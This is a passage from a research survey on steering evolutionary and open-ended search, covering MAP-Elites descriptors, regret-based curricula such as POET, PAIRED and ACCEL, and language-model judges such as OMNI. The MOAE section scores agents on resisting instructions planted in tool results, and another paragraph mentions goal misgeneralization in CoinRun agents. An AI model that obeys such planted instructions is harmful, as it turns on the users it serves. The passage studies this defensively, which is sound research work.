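If the descriptor is instead the value of the first bit, there are only two niches. Starting from five ones, the search can reach at most six ones, when it flips the first bit from 0 to 1 and the child lands in the empty niche. After that, a child with more ones than the occupant of its niche scores lower, so the algorithm discards it. The archive ends up with 0000000000 in one niche and 1000000000 in the other, and the search never finds the string of ten ones.

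Both versions use the same score, mutation, admission rule and parent selection rule, so the descriptor alone explains the difference. To choose the better descriptor, a designer must suspect that the number of ones matters but doesn't need to know whether more or fewer is better. Kistemaker and Whiteson made the same point about descriptors in novelty search.

Using the score itself as the descriptor would work just as well in this puzzle, because each number of ones has a different score. But the score worked badly as a descriptor in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, so a descriptor that works on one problem can fail on another. A designer who can't name the right features may be able to learn a descriptor from people's judgements of which candidates are alike.

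### What diversity costs

The more niches an archive fills, the less effort the search spends on any one of them. With N filled niches and uniform selection, each niche supplies 1/N of the parents. The soft-robot grid had 128 × 128 cells, so if the search had filled them all, the one cell a designer was interested in would have supplied about one parent in 16,000.

Mouret and Clune measured a drawback of this kind. They compared MAP-Elites with two conventional evolutionary algorithms, one of which also rewarded diversity, and gave all three the same number of evaluations. For each cell an algorithm filled, they checked how close its robot's performance came to the best that any run had found for that cell. MAP-Elites did significantly worse on this measure (p < 0.01), although it filled far more of the grid. The performance of the best robot overall did not differ significantly between the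 algorithms. Mouret and Clune attribute the weaker result to MAP-Elites spreading its evaluations over many more cells, and expect longer runs to close the gap. They didn't test this, and they describe all their data as preliminary, with only five to eight finished runs per algorithm.

In another experiment, searching for diverse solutions did not make the best one worse. Small neural networks had to detect patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel retina, and the grid sorted them by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm on every measure, including the performance of the best single network. Mouret and Clune think this is because the problem is deceptive.

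The figure 1/N also overstates the loss, because parents in other niches can produce candidates for the niche a designer wants. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of the retina networks, they found that parents usually came from nearby cells, but that full lineages crossed much of the grid. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. A designer who drops every other niche may therefore lose stepping stones to good candidates in the wanted one.

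Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, look for a way to use fewer evaluations without giving up any niches. They argue that the best candidates in different niches probably have a lot in common genetically, despite behaving differently. If so, a search can concentrate on the part of the genetic space that these candidates share and still fill the grid.

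### Picking parents unevenly

A designer can also favour the wanted niche when picking parents. If it has weight w and each of the others has weight 1, its share of the parents is

w/(w + N − 1)

With 100 filled niches and w = 100, the wanted niche supplies about half of the parents instead of 1%. Each other niche drops from 1% to about 0.5%, so the search takes about twice as long to discover anything reachable only from that niche. Coverage, the share of possible niches that the search fills, grows more slowly away from the target. With an extreme weight, the archive still stores unusual candidates, but the search almost never picks them as parents.

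Favouring high-scoring parents can bring deception back. Suppose the ten-bit archive holds one string for each number of ones from zero to nine, and the search picks each parent with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Only the string with nine ones is a single flip from the goal, but its score is 0, so it becomes the parent about once in 12,800 picks. The last step then takes about 128,000 evaluations on average, compared with 100 under uniform selection. Random guessing would be much faster. If the search picked half of its parents uniformly, the last step would take at most about 200 evaluations on average.

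Many systems nevertheless favour high-scoring parents, which is reasonable when such parents tend to produce better children. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents and also favours parents with few children. Mouret and Clune tried several other biases, such as favouring cells with empty or high-performing neighbours, but none did better than uniform selection in their preliminary tests. They wanted to improve the whole grid, so their tests don't show how well a bias toward one wanted region would work.

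### Aimed mutations and what the archive admits

Each of these methods changes which candidates reproduce but leaves mutation random. A language model can instead be told what to improve. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this produces the requested improvement, and how often the resulting child then enters the archive.

MOAE evolves a short set of written rules that tell an AI agent how to plan, use its tools, check its work and stop. The model behind the agent doesn't change. In the main experiment the agent plans trips, and an evaluator scores each attempt on three objectives:

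- Task: how many of the traveller's requirements the plan meets.
- Trajectory: whether the agent gathers the right information through valid tool calls, without repeating itself.
- Safety: how well the agent resists instructions planted in the results its tools return.

The archive keeps every candidate that no other dominates, and it has no grid. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In each generation, the search makes one child for each objective. It picks a parent that is strong on that objective, and a language model rewrites the parent's rules using the evaluator's comments on what went wrong. For the trajectory and safety objectives, the parent must also have a task score within 0.02 of the best in the archive. Each travel request gets one initial attempt and two generations of three children.

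With the model Gemma-4-31B-it as the agent, 180 requests produced 1,080 mutations, 360 for each objective:

| Objective of the mutation | Child beat its parent on that objective | Child entered the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 20.6% | 43.6% |
| Trajectory | 13.1% | 38.6% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 40.3% |
| All three together | 19.5% | 40.8% |

Only about one mutation in five improved the objective it targeted, but the archive admitted about twice that many children. Jiang and colleagues explain that admission depends on all three objectives. Suppose a mutation meant to improve safety produces a child that is slightly less safe than its parent but plans a better trip. The parent doesn't dominate this child, so the child can enter the archive even though the mutation failed.

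Both percentages are shares of all 1,080 mutations, so at least 21.3% of mutations entered the archive without improving their objective. These mutations make up more than half of all admissions. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the full method has a lower admission rate of 35.6%, but at that rate they would still make up about 45% of admissions.

A child can also improve on the objective its mutation targeted and still not enter the archive. For one request, a trip from Columbus to Newark, the first attempt had a safety risk of 0.90, and the safety mutation produced a child with a risk of 0.30. However, the task mutation produced a child with a risk of 0.23 and the same scores on the other two objectives, so it dominated the safety child.

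The loose admission rule helps with steering because it lets a designer choose between the stored candidates after the search. On the Gemma runs, choosing the candidate with the best task score for each request gave an average task score of 0.871 and a safety risk of 0.247. Choosing the safest candidate from the same searches gave 0.650 and 0.063. If the designer's preferences change, MOAE only requires a new choice from the stored candidates, while a search that adds up the objectives with fixed weights generally has to run again. The choice is still limited to the candidates produced in seven attempts.

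Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The full method raised the task score by 0.096 over the agent's original rules. The gain fell to 0.087 without the archive and to 0.044 without the aimed mutations. Aimed mutations can therefore be useful even if most miss, since an evaluator checks every child. A second evaluator, which gave the search no feedback, also measured a task improvement of 0.088.

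### Archive settings rarely transfer

A designer also has to decide how many candidates to keep, how often to explore, and whether to divide the population into islands. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested whether any such settings work well in general. They define a harness as the rules that decide which earlier programs a language model should develop further. They compared 30 harnesses on all 12 combinations of three mathematical problems and four language models, generating more than 3.1 million candidates. One problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

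Their baseline was a greedy search that always develops the best program so far. They then added one feature at a time:

- Archive size: picking parents from the best 10, 20 or 30 programs, instead of the single best, gave no significant improvement on any combination.
- Exploration: sometimes picking a parent from all earlier programs helped on some combinations and hurt on others. The best harness overall did this 20% of the time. Its advantage looked significant at first (p = 0.023) but disappeared after correction for the number of harnesses tested (p = 0.678).
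- Islands and MAP-Elites: the full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, includes both and came last in the overall comparison.
- Tree search: this method judges a program by its best descendant and gives a bonus to programs that the search has rarely developed. It helped most on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

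None of the 30 harnesses was significantly better than the greedy search across all 12 combinations. Each harness had only five runs per combination, so modest improvements could have gone undetected. The study also provides little evidence about MAP-Elites as a way to pick parents, because OpenEvolve uses its grid only to choose extra programs to show the language model as inspiration.

Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the harness during the run. A run's best score by the halfway point was strongly correlated with its final score on most combinations. In simulations based on the recorded runs, they started 12 runs with various harnesses and cut them to five, then two, then one as the scores came in. This averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five greedy runs with the same total budget. Most of the gain came from the Heilbronn problem, and with one of the four models the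 method scored worse than greedy search even there. Dropping runs that start slowly can also discard runs that would have succeeded later, for the same reason that selecting on fitness can discard stepping stones.

### Fitting the archive to the problem

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) fits the archive to each problem before the main search begins. A grid works badly if its cells don't match the candidates. For example, if a designer divides loop counts from 0 to 100 into ten equal intervals, but nearly all programs have between two and nine loops, those programs all compete for one cell.

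LEVI avoids this by first asking a language model for several programs that work in fundamentally different ways. It keeps even the weak ones, because they show how widely programs can vary. LEVI then makes variants of these programs, measures the features of the whole collection and rescales them to a common range. It places about 50 cells where programs occur in that feature space. During the search, it favours parents with higher scores, but applies this preference at several strengths in parallel so that some picks remain more exploratory.

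Tanveer tested the archive on two scheduling problems, with three runs of each version:

| Version | Transaction scheduling | Spot scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full LEVI | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Without the varied starting programs and the calibration | 62.8 | 42.3 |
| With a simpler descriptor | 68.0 | 45.2 |

Removing the starting programs and the calibration lowered scores on both problems, but Tanveer removed them together, so it's unclear which matters more. Using a descriptor with two features instead of six made almost no difference on transaction scheduling, where one family of algorithms dominated. On spot scheduling, where several families were worth keeping, it lowered the score by five points, though one of the three runs reached 49.3, close to the full version's score.

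Tanveer concludes that a better search method can substitute for a larger language model. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the harness comparison by Gupta and colleagues if LEVI's advantage comes partly from fitting the archive to each problem. LEVI's descriptors differ from problem to problem, and for one problem Tanveer wrote five special measurements of how a program moves between states. With the same model and number of evaluations, LEVI scored 67.6 on transaction scheduling and OpenEvolve scored 59.9. But OpenEvolve also did worst in the harness comparison, and Tanveer's test didn't include a simple greedy search.

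A designer with a particular target should therefore work on the descriptor before adjusting the archive's size or the number of islands. Generating a varied set of candidates first will show whether the descriptor separates them and whether any fall near the target. The designer can then favour parents in the wanted region, but should keep picking some from elsewhere and compare a few settings in short trial runs. This advice combines results from different systems, and none of these studies tested it as a whole. Gupta and colleagues and Tanveer also measured only whether the final score went up, not whether a search could produce more candidates of the kind a designer asked for.

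An archive with a fixed descriptor also limits how long the search can keep producing new kinds of solutions. The soft-robot grid can show how speed depends on bone and body size, but it has no cells for differences that nobody thought to measure. Splitting its cells makes the map finer without adding new features. Mouret and Clune write that MAP-Elites therefore "cannot exhibit open-ended evolution". They contrast it with nature, which creates new niches while filling old ones, as when beavers create environments in which other species can specialize.

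## Steering by the tasks and environments the search generates

A search can escape a fixed set of niches by inventing new problems along with their solutions. The designer can then also steer the search by influencing which tasks can arise and which of them the agents train on.

### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved two-dimensional obstacle courses together with the two-legged robots that cross them. A few numbers describe each course, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the robot. The agent earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when its agent reaches the end with at least 230 points.

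A run starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

1. Create courses. POET picks courses whose agents score at least 200 and changes their numbers at random, for example by making the stumps 0.2 higher. It discards any new course on which the agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to those least like earlier courses.
2. Train agents. Each agent practises on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies (ES), tries many random variations of a network and shifts the network toward the ones that scored well.
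3. Transfer agents. POET regularly tries agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The search caps the number of active courses and removes the oldest to make room for new ones. The 50-to-300 filter is a minimal criterion applied to tasks, and it keeps their difficulty matched to what the agents can currently do. The role of novelty is less certain in the walking experiment, where Wang and colleagues also describe admitting the lowest-scoring courses first when too many pass the filter.

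Transfers were essential. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. POET solved courses in the hardest category when transfers were on, but solved none in three runs without them.

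The original novelty measure compared the courses' parameters, so it captured only differences the designers had listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares courses by how agents rank on them. The system runs all current and archived agents on a course, limits extreme scores, and converts the agents' ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three agents' ranks are (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on a course with stumps. The distance between these courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the agents rank the same on a rougher course as on flat ground, the distance between those two courses is 0, however different they look.

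This measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety of courses, but a designer can use it for almost any kind of task. However, the designer no longer chooses which features make tasks count as different, and so loses one way to steer the search.

### Could the walkers have learned the courses directly?

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on them from scratch with ES, five times per course for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 13.6 on high stumps, 17.9 on wide gaps, 19.2 on a mixture of obstacles, 24.0 on oversized stairs and 39.6 on rough ground. POET's own agents had scored above 230 on every course. The new agents typically walked to a difficult obstacle and stopped there, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

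In a stronger comparison, new agents trained on a curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually raised each obstacle parameter until it reached the target course. These agents often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty categories, but failed on the harder two. They had as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, but this count left out the steps POET had used to train agents on other branches.

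Enhanced POET produced a similar result with 15 courses from five runs. Direct training and a curriculum that slowly raised the terrain to its full height both did significantly worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of a run (p < 0.01). This was true whether they used ES or PPO, a standard RL algorithm.

As with Picbreeder, the researchers chose the targets from what the open-ended search had already produced. The experiments show that POET can solve courses that direct training can't, but they don't show that it would solve a difficult course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET "cannot guarantee reaching a particular preconceived target". A designer can adjust the difficulty limits, the reward and the range of obstacles, but can't specify a particular course that the agents should eventually cross.

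### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's difficulty limits of 50 and 300 make sense only for this walking task. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) look for a more general way to choose tasks. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a teacher program sets them. If the teacher places the walls at random, it rarely produces anything like a maze. If it is rewarded whenever the agent fails, it can make the goal unreachable.

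They instead reward the teacher for regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ stands for the environment's parameters, π is the agent's policy, π* is the best policy for that environment, and U is the expected return. An impossible maze has zero regret because even the best policy fails. A maze the agent has fully mastered also has zero regret.

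The best policy is usually unknown, so their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent called the antagonist. Both agents attempt each maze several times, and PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return. The teacher and the antagonist are trained to increase this estimate, while the main agent is trained to reduce it. If faster solutions earn more reward, the teacher does best by choosing the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. The mazes therefore become harder as the main agent improves.

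Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts on one difficult maze and 18% on another. Agents whose teacher was rewarded for their failures succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail on a solvable maze, the measured regret is zero and the teacher gets no reward for choosing it. The teacher is also hard to train, although *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports changes that made PAIRED perform about as well as methods that replay stored levels.

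One of those replay methods, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), has no trained teacher. It generates levels at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) adds evolution to this method. The resulting algorithm, ACCEL, works as follows:

1. Generate a simple level, such as an empty room, and estimate the agent's regret on it. Store the level if the regret is high enough.
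2. Pick a stored level and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing walls.
4. Estimate the regret on the edited level, and store it if the regret is high enough.

ACCEL relies on small edits to a level usually changing its regret only slightly, so that slightly edited versions of a useful level are often useful too. On mazes much larger than any in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for PLR.

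ACCEL also used less than 0.5% as many simulation steps as POET to reach walking courses of similar difficulty. But POET produces many specialists, while ACCEL trains a single agent to handle all courses. That agent solved only 12% of a varied set of extremely challenging courses. A designer who needs a robot for one particular hard course may be better off with specialists, provided the search happens to produce the right one.

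Without an antagonist, these methods estimate regret from the agent's own experience. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common ways. One measures how often and by how much an attempt goes better than the agent predicted. The other uses the agent's highest return so far on a level as a stand-in for the best possible return. Both can miss solvable levels on which the agent has never done well. For tasks that end in either success or failure, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. All these methods measure whether a task is worth practising now, but not whether the designer cares about it.

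### When the highest regret is on the wrong task

Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross a forest floor full of stumps, but the task generator can also make courses with gaps. The best possible return is 300 on either type of course. The robot's current return is 220 on stumps and 60 on gaps, so its regret is 80 on stumps and 240 on gaps. A teacher that maximizes regret will choose courses with gaps.

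If each round of practice adds 20 points on the chosen course and has no effect on the other, the teacher will choose gaps for eight rounds before the two regrets are equal. Four rounds on stumps, the course the designer cares about, would have been enough to reach 300 points there.

With enough training, this may only waste time. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the theoretical guarantee that, under certain conditions on the rewards, if neither the agent nor the teacher can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent can solve every solvable level. That would include the stumps. But Dennis and colleagues note that training several learners together doesn't always reach such a point.

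The irrelevant task can also do lasting harm if no single policy is best at both. Suppose the agent has to settle on one of two gaits:

| Gait | Return on stumps | Return on gaps | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High steps | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Long leaps | 200 | 250 | 100 |

The agent minimizes its largest regret by choosing long leaps, even though high steps are better for the forest. The guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that one policy can succeed wherever success is possible.

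The designer could remove gaps from the generator. Dennis and colleagues say that automatic environment design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the final environment. The designer could instead multiply each regret by a relevance weight. With a weight of 1, stumps score 80, and with a weight of 0.1, gaps score 24, so the teacher starts with stumps.

But someone has to choose the weight of 0.1, and a task can be useful without looking relevant. A designer who wanted a fast walker on flat ground would probably have given stumps a low weight. In the POET run described above, that could have prevented the agent from learning to stand up.

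Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, shows how to keep regret and relevance separate. His method, MADRID, searches for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent already trained to play football. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and stores high-regret situations for each cell, measuring regret against other policies. Someone interested in weaknesses near one goal can look there, even if regret is higher elsewhere. This applies the idea of MAP-Elites to tasks, with position as the descriptor and regret as the score. But MADRID is a diagnostic tool, and doesn't test whether training on a chosen region improves the agent there.

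### Curricula with a destination

Other methods start from a target distribution, a statement of which tasks the agent should eventually handle and how often each will occur. Klink and colleagues introduced one such method, self-paced deep RL, in 2020, and *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this line of work. The self-paced method chooses a training distribution p that balances the agent's current success against closeness to the target distribution μ:

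maximize E[ J(π, c) ] − α · KL(p ‖ μ), with tasks c drawn from p

J is again the expected return, here on a single task, and KL measures how far p is from μ. A larger α keeps the curriculum p closer to the target μ. Without other constraints, the best p weights each task c in proportion to μ(c) · exp(J(π, c)/α).

Suppose the target is 90% stumps and 10% flat ground, and the agent currently scores 50 on stumps and 250 on flat ground. With α at 50, only about 14% of training is on stumps, because the agent still does badly there. With α at 500, the share rises to about 86%. Raising α during training therefore shifts training from tasks the agent can already do to tasks the designer wants.

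As α rises further, p approaches μ, so the variety of training tasks approaches the variety in the target. If the target is a single course, the method becomes ordinary directed search, while a target that covers a broad family of courses preserves more variety, but only within that family.

These methods also need a way to create or choose tasks between the current ones and the target. Relying only on making task parameters more similar to the target's can be misleading. For example, ACCEL produced three mazes from the same ancestor, and they look alike from the starting point but require the agent to go in different directions.

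*Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) trains a neural network to represent tasks compactly and measures closeness to the target in that representation. When the agent's average return passes a threshold, the method predicts representations closer to the target, converts them back into task parameters and adds random noise. The designer can therefore specify a target without writing every intermediate task by hand.

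The curricula that Wang and colleagues compared with POET also moved steadily toward a stated target. They worked on many of the easier courses but not on the hardest, which is a warning for this approach. A better measure of closeness to the target might lead to a better route, but those experiments didn't try one. Even a perfect measure would leave out stepping stones that don't resemble the target. The two comparisons recorded only success on the target course, so they can't show how much breadth an agent gains or loses when its curriculum is aimed at a single course.

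### What the task encoding leaves out

Designers control generated tasks most strongly through the encoding, the set of parameters or rules from which the system builds them. The original POET could combine stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness up to fixed maximum values, so it could not produce a river or a moving obstacle. Every agent also earned reward for moving forward. Wang and colleagues suggest evolving the reward as well in future work.

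An encoding can keep unwanted tasks out completely, but it also keeps out useful tasks that the designer didn't think of. In one ACCEL experiment, the training courses contained stumps, gaps and rough ground, but no stairs. The agents later solved 44% of test courses with stumps, 61% with gaps and 73% with rough ground, but only 12% with stairs. This is what one would expect if leaving stairs out of training hurt performance, but stairs may also be harder.

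The encoding also limits how long the search keeps producing new challenges. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET replaced the fixed list of obstacles with small networks that generate the terrain, much like those that generate Picbreeder's images. Its count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly in the second half. Wang and colleagues expect even this version to run out of new courses eventually, because the robot can physically cross only a limited range of them.

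This is good evidence of continuing novelty, but the observer is the system's own collection of agents. A course can test those agents in a new way without teaching a person anything new. The count also doesn't distinguish courses the designer needs from those the designer would never use.

Regret can sometimes lead a search toward the tasks a designer needs. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin would have high regret on levels where the coin isn't at the end, so a teacher that favors high regret would choose those levels more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret-based training to this kind of problem. One version can replay only levels that the original generator has produced, so it can't help if the generator always puts the coin at the end. Another version edits levels and may be able to create some with the coin elsewhere, depending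 on which edits the designer allows.

Generated tasks therefore meet the four tests of directability to different degrees. A designer can state a target as a distribution over tasks, but only in terms that the encoding can express. Regret-based training has improved results on unseen mazes and walking courses, while curricula aimed at a single hard course have failed on courses that POET solved. Changing direction during a run should be easy in principle, because the system keeps choosing new tasks and the designer could swap the target distribution. But none of these experiments did so, and agents may keep behaviors learned on earlier tasks. Enhanced POET has shown the most sustained novelty, but it gives the designer no way to specify a target.

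In ordinary RL, the designer has to choose training tasks as well as a reward function, so a task generator doesn't replace the reward function. It automates decisions about difficulty, which a program can measure from the agents' scores. A task's relevance depends on what the designer wants and on which unfamiliar tasks may later prove useful, and OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use language models to judge it.

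## Steering by human judgement and by models of it

A designer who can't write down what makes a robot or a task promising may still recognize a promising one on sight. In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function and picks the parents of each generation from a screen, as visitors to Picbreeder do. But people get tired. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, cite an estimate that a typical session lasts only 10 to 20 generations, and they expect most significant discoveries to take longer.

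### Thirty choices instead of hundreds

Their own system leaves most of the exploring to novelty search. The screen shows 12 robots, each drawn as a trail through one of the two mazes that Lehman and Stanley had used. The user selects the trails that look promising and presses one of three buttons:

- Step makes one new generation from the selected robots, as in ordinary interactive evolution.
- Novelty breeds 250 variants of the selected robots and runs novelty search in the background until it has enough new behaviours to fill the screen, with the most novel ones first.
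- Optimize runs a fitness search from the selected robots, which is useful when one of them has almost reached the goal.

Six people who already knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. If they got stuck and restarted, the discarded attempts still counted toward their totals. Woolley and Stanley compared them with three automatic methods, each with 30 runs per maze:

| Method | Average evaluations, medium maze | Average evaluations, hard maze |
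|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Fitness search on straight-line distance | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Fitness search on waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 |

On the hard maze, users made 32 choices on average, or about one for every 234 robots evaluated. Viewing all the robots 12 at a time would have taken more than 600 screens. The average run lasted under seven minutes, including users' thinking time, and was 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone.

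Users could see the whole maze, but that doesn't fully explain their advantage. The waypoint search tests this explanation by rewarding a robot for each marker it passes along the correct route, with partial credit for approaching the next one. This removes the deception that made straight-line distance fail as a score, but the search still needed 3.6 times as many evaluations as people did. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice things that are hard to put into a formula, such as needless loops in a trail.

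The study has no group of users who had only the Step button, so it doesn't measure how many choices novelty search saved. The number of choices also varied a lot between runs. On the medium maze, the average was 30 and the standard deviation was 40. A long program also takes far longer to judge than a maze trail, which takes a second or two. At one choice per 234 candidates, the 3.1 million programs in Gupta and colleagues' comparison would have required about 13,000 choices.

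### Models that judge which tasks are interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as a "model of interestingness" to choose training tasks for an RL agent. A language model doesn't get tired, and its training data contain a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or dull.

OMNI first measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task. It keeps two running averages of that rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly, adjusts both to give more weight to changes at low success rates, and compares them. A large gap in either direction means the agent is learning or forgetting the task, so OMNI sets that task more often. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard but leaves endless variations on things the agent already does.

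The system then gives the language model a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent does well, and prompts it to predict which other tasks a person would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. Suppose one interesting task has a weight of 0.1 and nine boring ones have 0.2 each. The filter raises the share of training the agent spends on the interesting task from about 5% to about 98%.

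Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three environments, with ten runs of each method. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen. One comparison method chose tasks uniformly at random and the other used learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks the agent learned, meaning a success rate of at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in AI2-THOR:

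| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as an idealized judge that the researchers built for comparison. But the researchers also decided which tasks counted as boring. In the main Crafter experiment, these were tasks that asked for more of the same thing, such as seven pieces of wood instead of one. Further tests used synonyms and combinations of tasks. These results show that a model can recognize repetition, which is easier than predicting which unfamiliar task will be a stepping stone.

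The kitchen experiment is harder to interpret because GPT-4 invented the tasks for OMNI, while the other two methods drew random tasks that could require up to ten steps in sequence. Most of the random tasks were too difficult, so OMNI's lead may come largely from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

### Writing new worlds in code

OMNI-EPIC extends this approach from choosing tasks to programming them. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe a loop with these steps:

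1. Pick a random task from the archive and retrieve the most similar ones, including tasks the agent failed.
2. Prompt a language model to propose a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Have a model write the simulated world, the reward function and a separate function that checks for success.
4. Compare the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and discard it if a model judges it uninteresting.
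5. Train an agent on it, starting from an agent that solved a similar task.
6. If the agent succeeds, archive the task. If it fails, revise the task and try again, and after several failures archive it as failed.

In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too.

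Unlike the OMNI study, Faldor and colleagues did not compare their system with uniform sampling. They compared it with one version that had no archive and another that had no interestingness judgements and was guided only by difficulty. The full system covered significantly more of a map of task descriptions than either version. For this comparison, they assumed that agents would solve every task. They also ran each method only three times, which is too few for an exact version of the statistical test to give a p-value below 0.05.

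In five shorter runs with real training, the full system also created more tasks that were solvable, suitably difficult and interesting. However, another model judged whether they were interesting, which favours a system that selects tasks using a similar model's judgement.

The researchers also asked 50 people whether agents had completed their tasks. Their answers matched the success-checking code 72.7% of the time. Errors in that code affect steering because the archive passes them to the model that proposes the next tasks. For example, when an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing objects across them. This keeps the curriculum learnable, but a designer who needed a robot to push boxes across platforms would have to intervene.

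### Learning which differences matter to people

Judgement can also replace the hand-made descriptor of a MAP-Elites archive. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that shows an evaluator three candidates and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. The method learns from many such answers to describe each candidate with a few numbers, which become the axes of the archive.

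If the evaluator says that candidate 1 is more like candidate 2 than candidate 3, training reduces this loss:

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the learned descriptions, D is the distance between two of them, and m is a margin. If m is 1, distances of 3 to the similar candidate and 2.5 to the other give a loss of 1.5. Training reduces the first distance and increases the second. When they reach 1 and 4, the loss is zero.

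A separate score measures quality, and the evaluator never says which candidate is better. A designer can use this approach to define the kinds of variety to look for without naming any features, but not to specify which region of the archive they want. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) takes the same general approach and also combines a learned descriptor with MAP-Elites.

Despite the method's name, Ding and colleagues computed the answers in their two robot tasks instead of asking people. They used the true positions of a robot arm or a maze robot, so that they could compare the learned descriptor with the correct one. The QD score, the usual measure, sums the quality of the best candidate in each niche. Counting every arm solution found during the search, the learned descriptor scored 72.5 and the true one 74.8, while the best method without feedback scored 53.0. But in the final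 archive, which is what a designer receives, the learned descriptor scored only 56.4. In the maze, its final archive scored 22.5, about half of the 42.7 reached with the true descriptor. The search found good candidates and then lost many of them because its niches didn't match the real ones.

A third task was to produce varied images from a text prompt. The search defined diversity using DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of image similarity. In a blind study with 50 participants, 58.4% preferred the resulting set of images and 31.9% preferred a set that took the same amount of computation but was chosen only for matching the prompt. Two-thirds found the first set more diverse. The participants' judgements are better evidence of diversity than the distances DreamSim measured, because the search had relied on DreamSim.

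People judge similarity by what they can see, and their judgements may not meet Kistemaker and Whiteson's standard for a good descriptor. For example, two robots could fall over in much the same way even though only one is a small change away from walking.

### Scoring with a language model

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for both measurements, and evolves short texts instead of robots. To score the quality of a story about a spy and a politician, the system prompts the model to say whether the text is a high-quality story on that topic, and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. To place the story in the archive, it prompts the model in the same way about a trait, such as whether the story is a romance or a horror story. The designer only has to write the questions, without training the model on these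 particular judgements.

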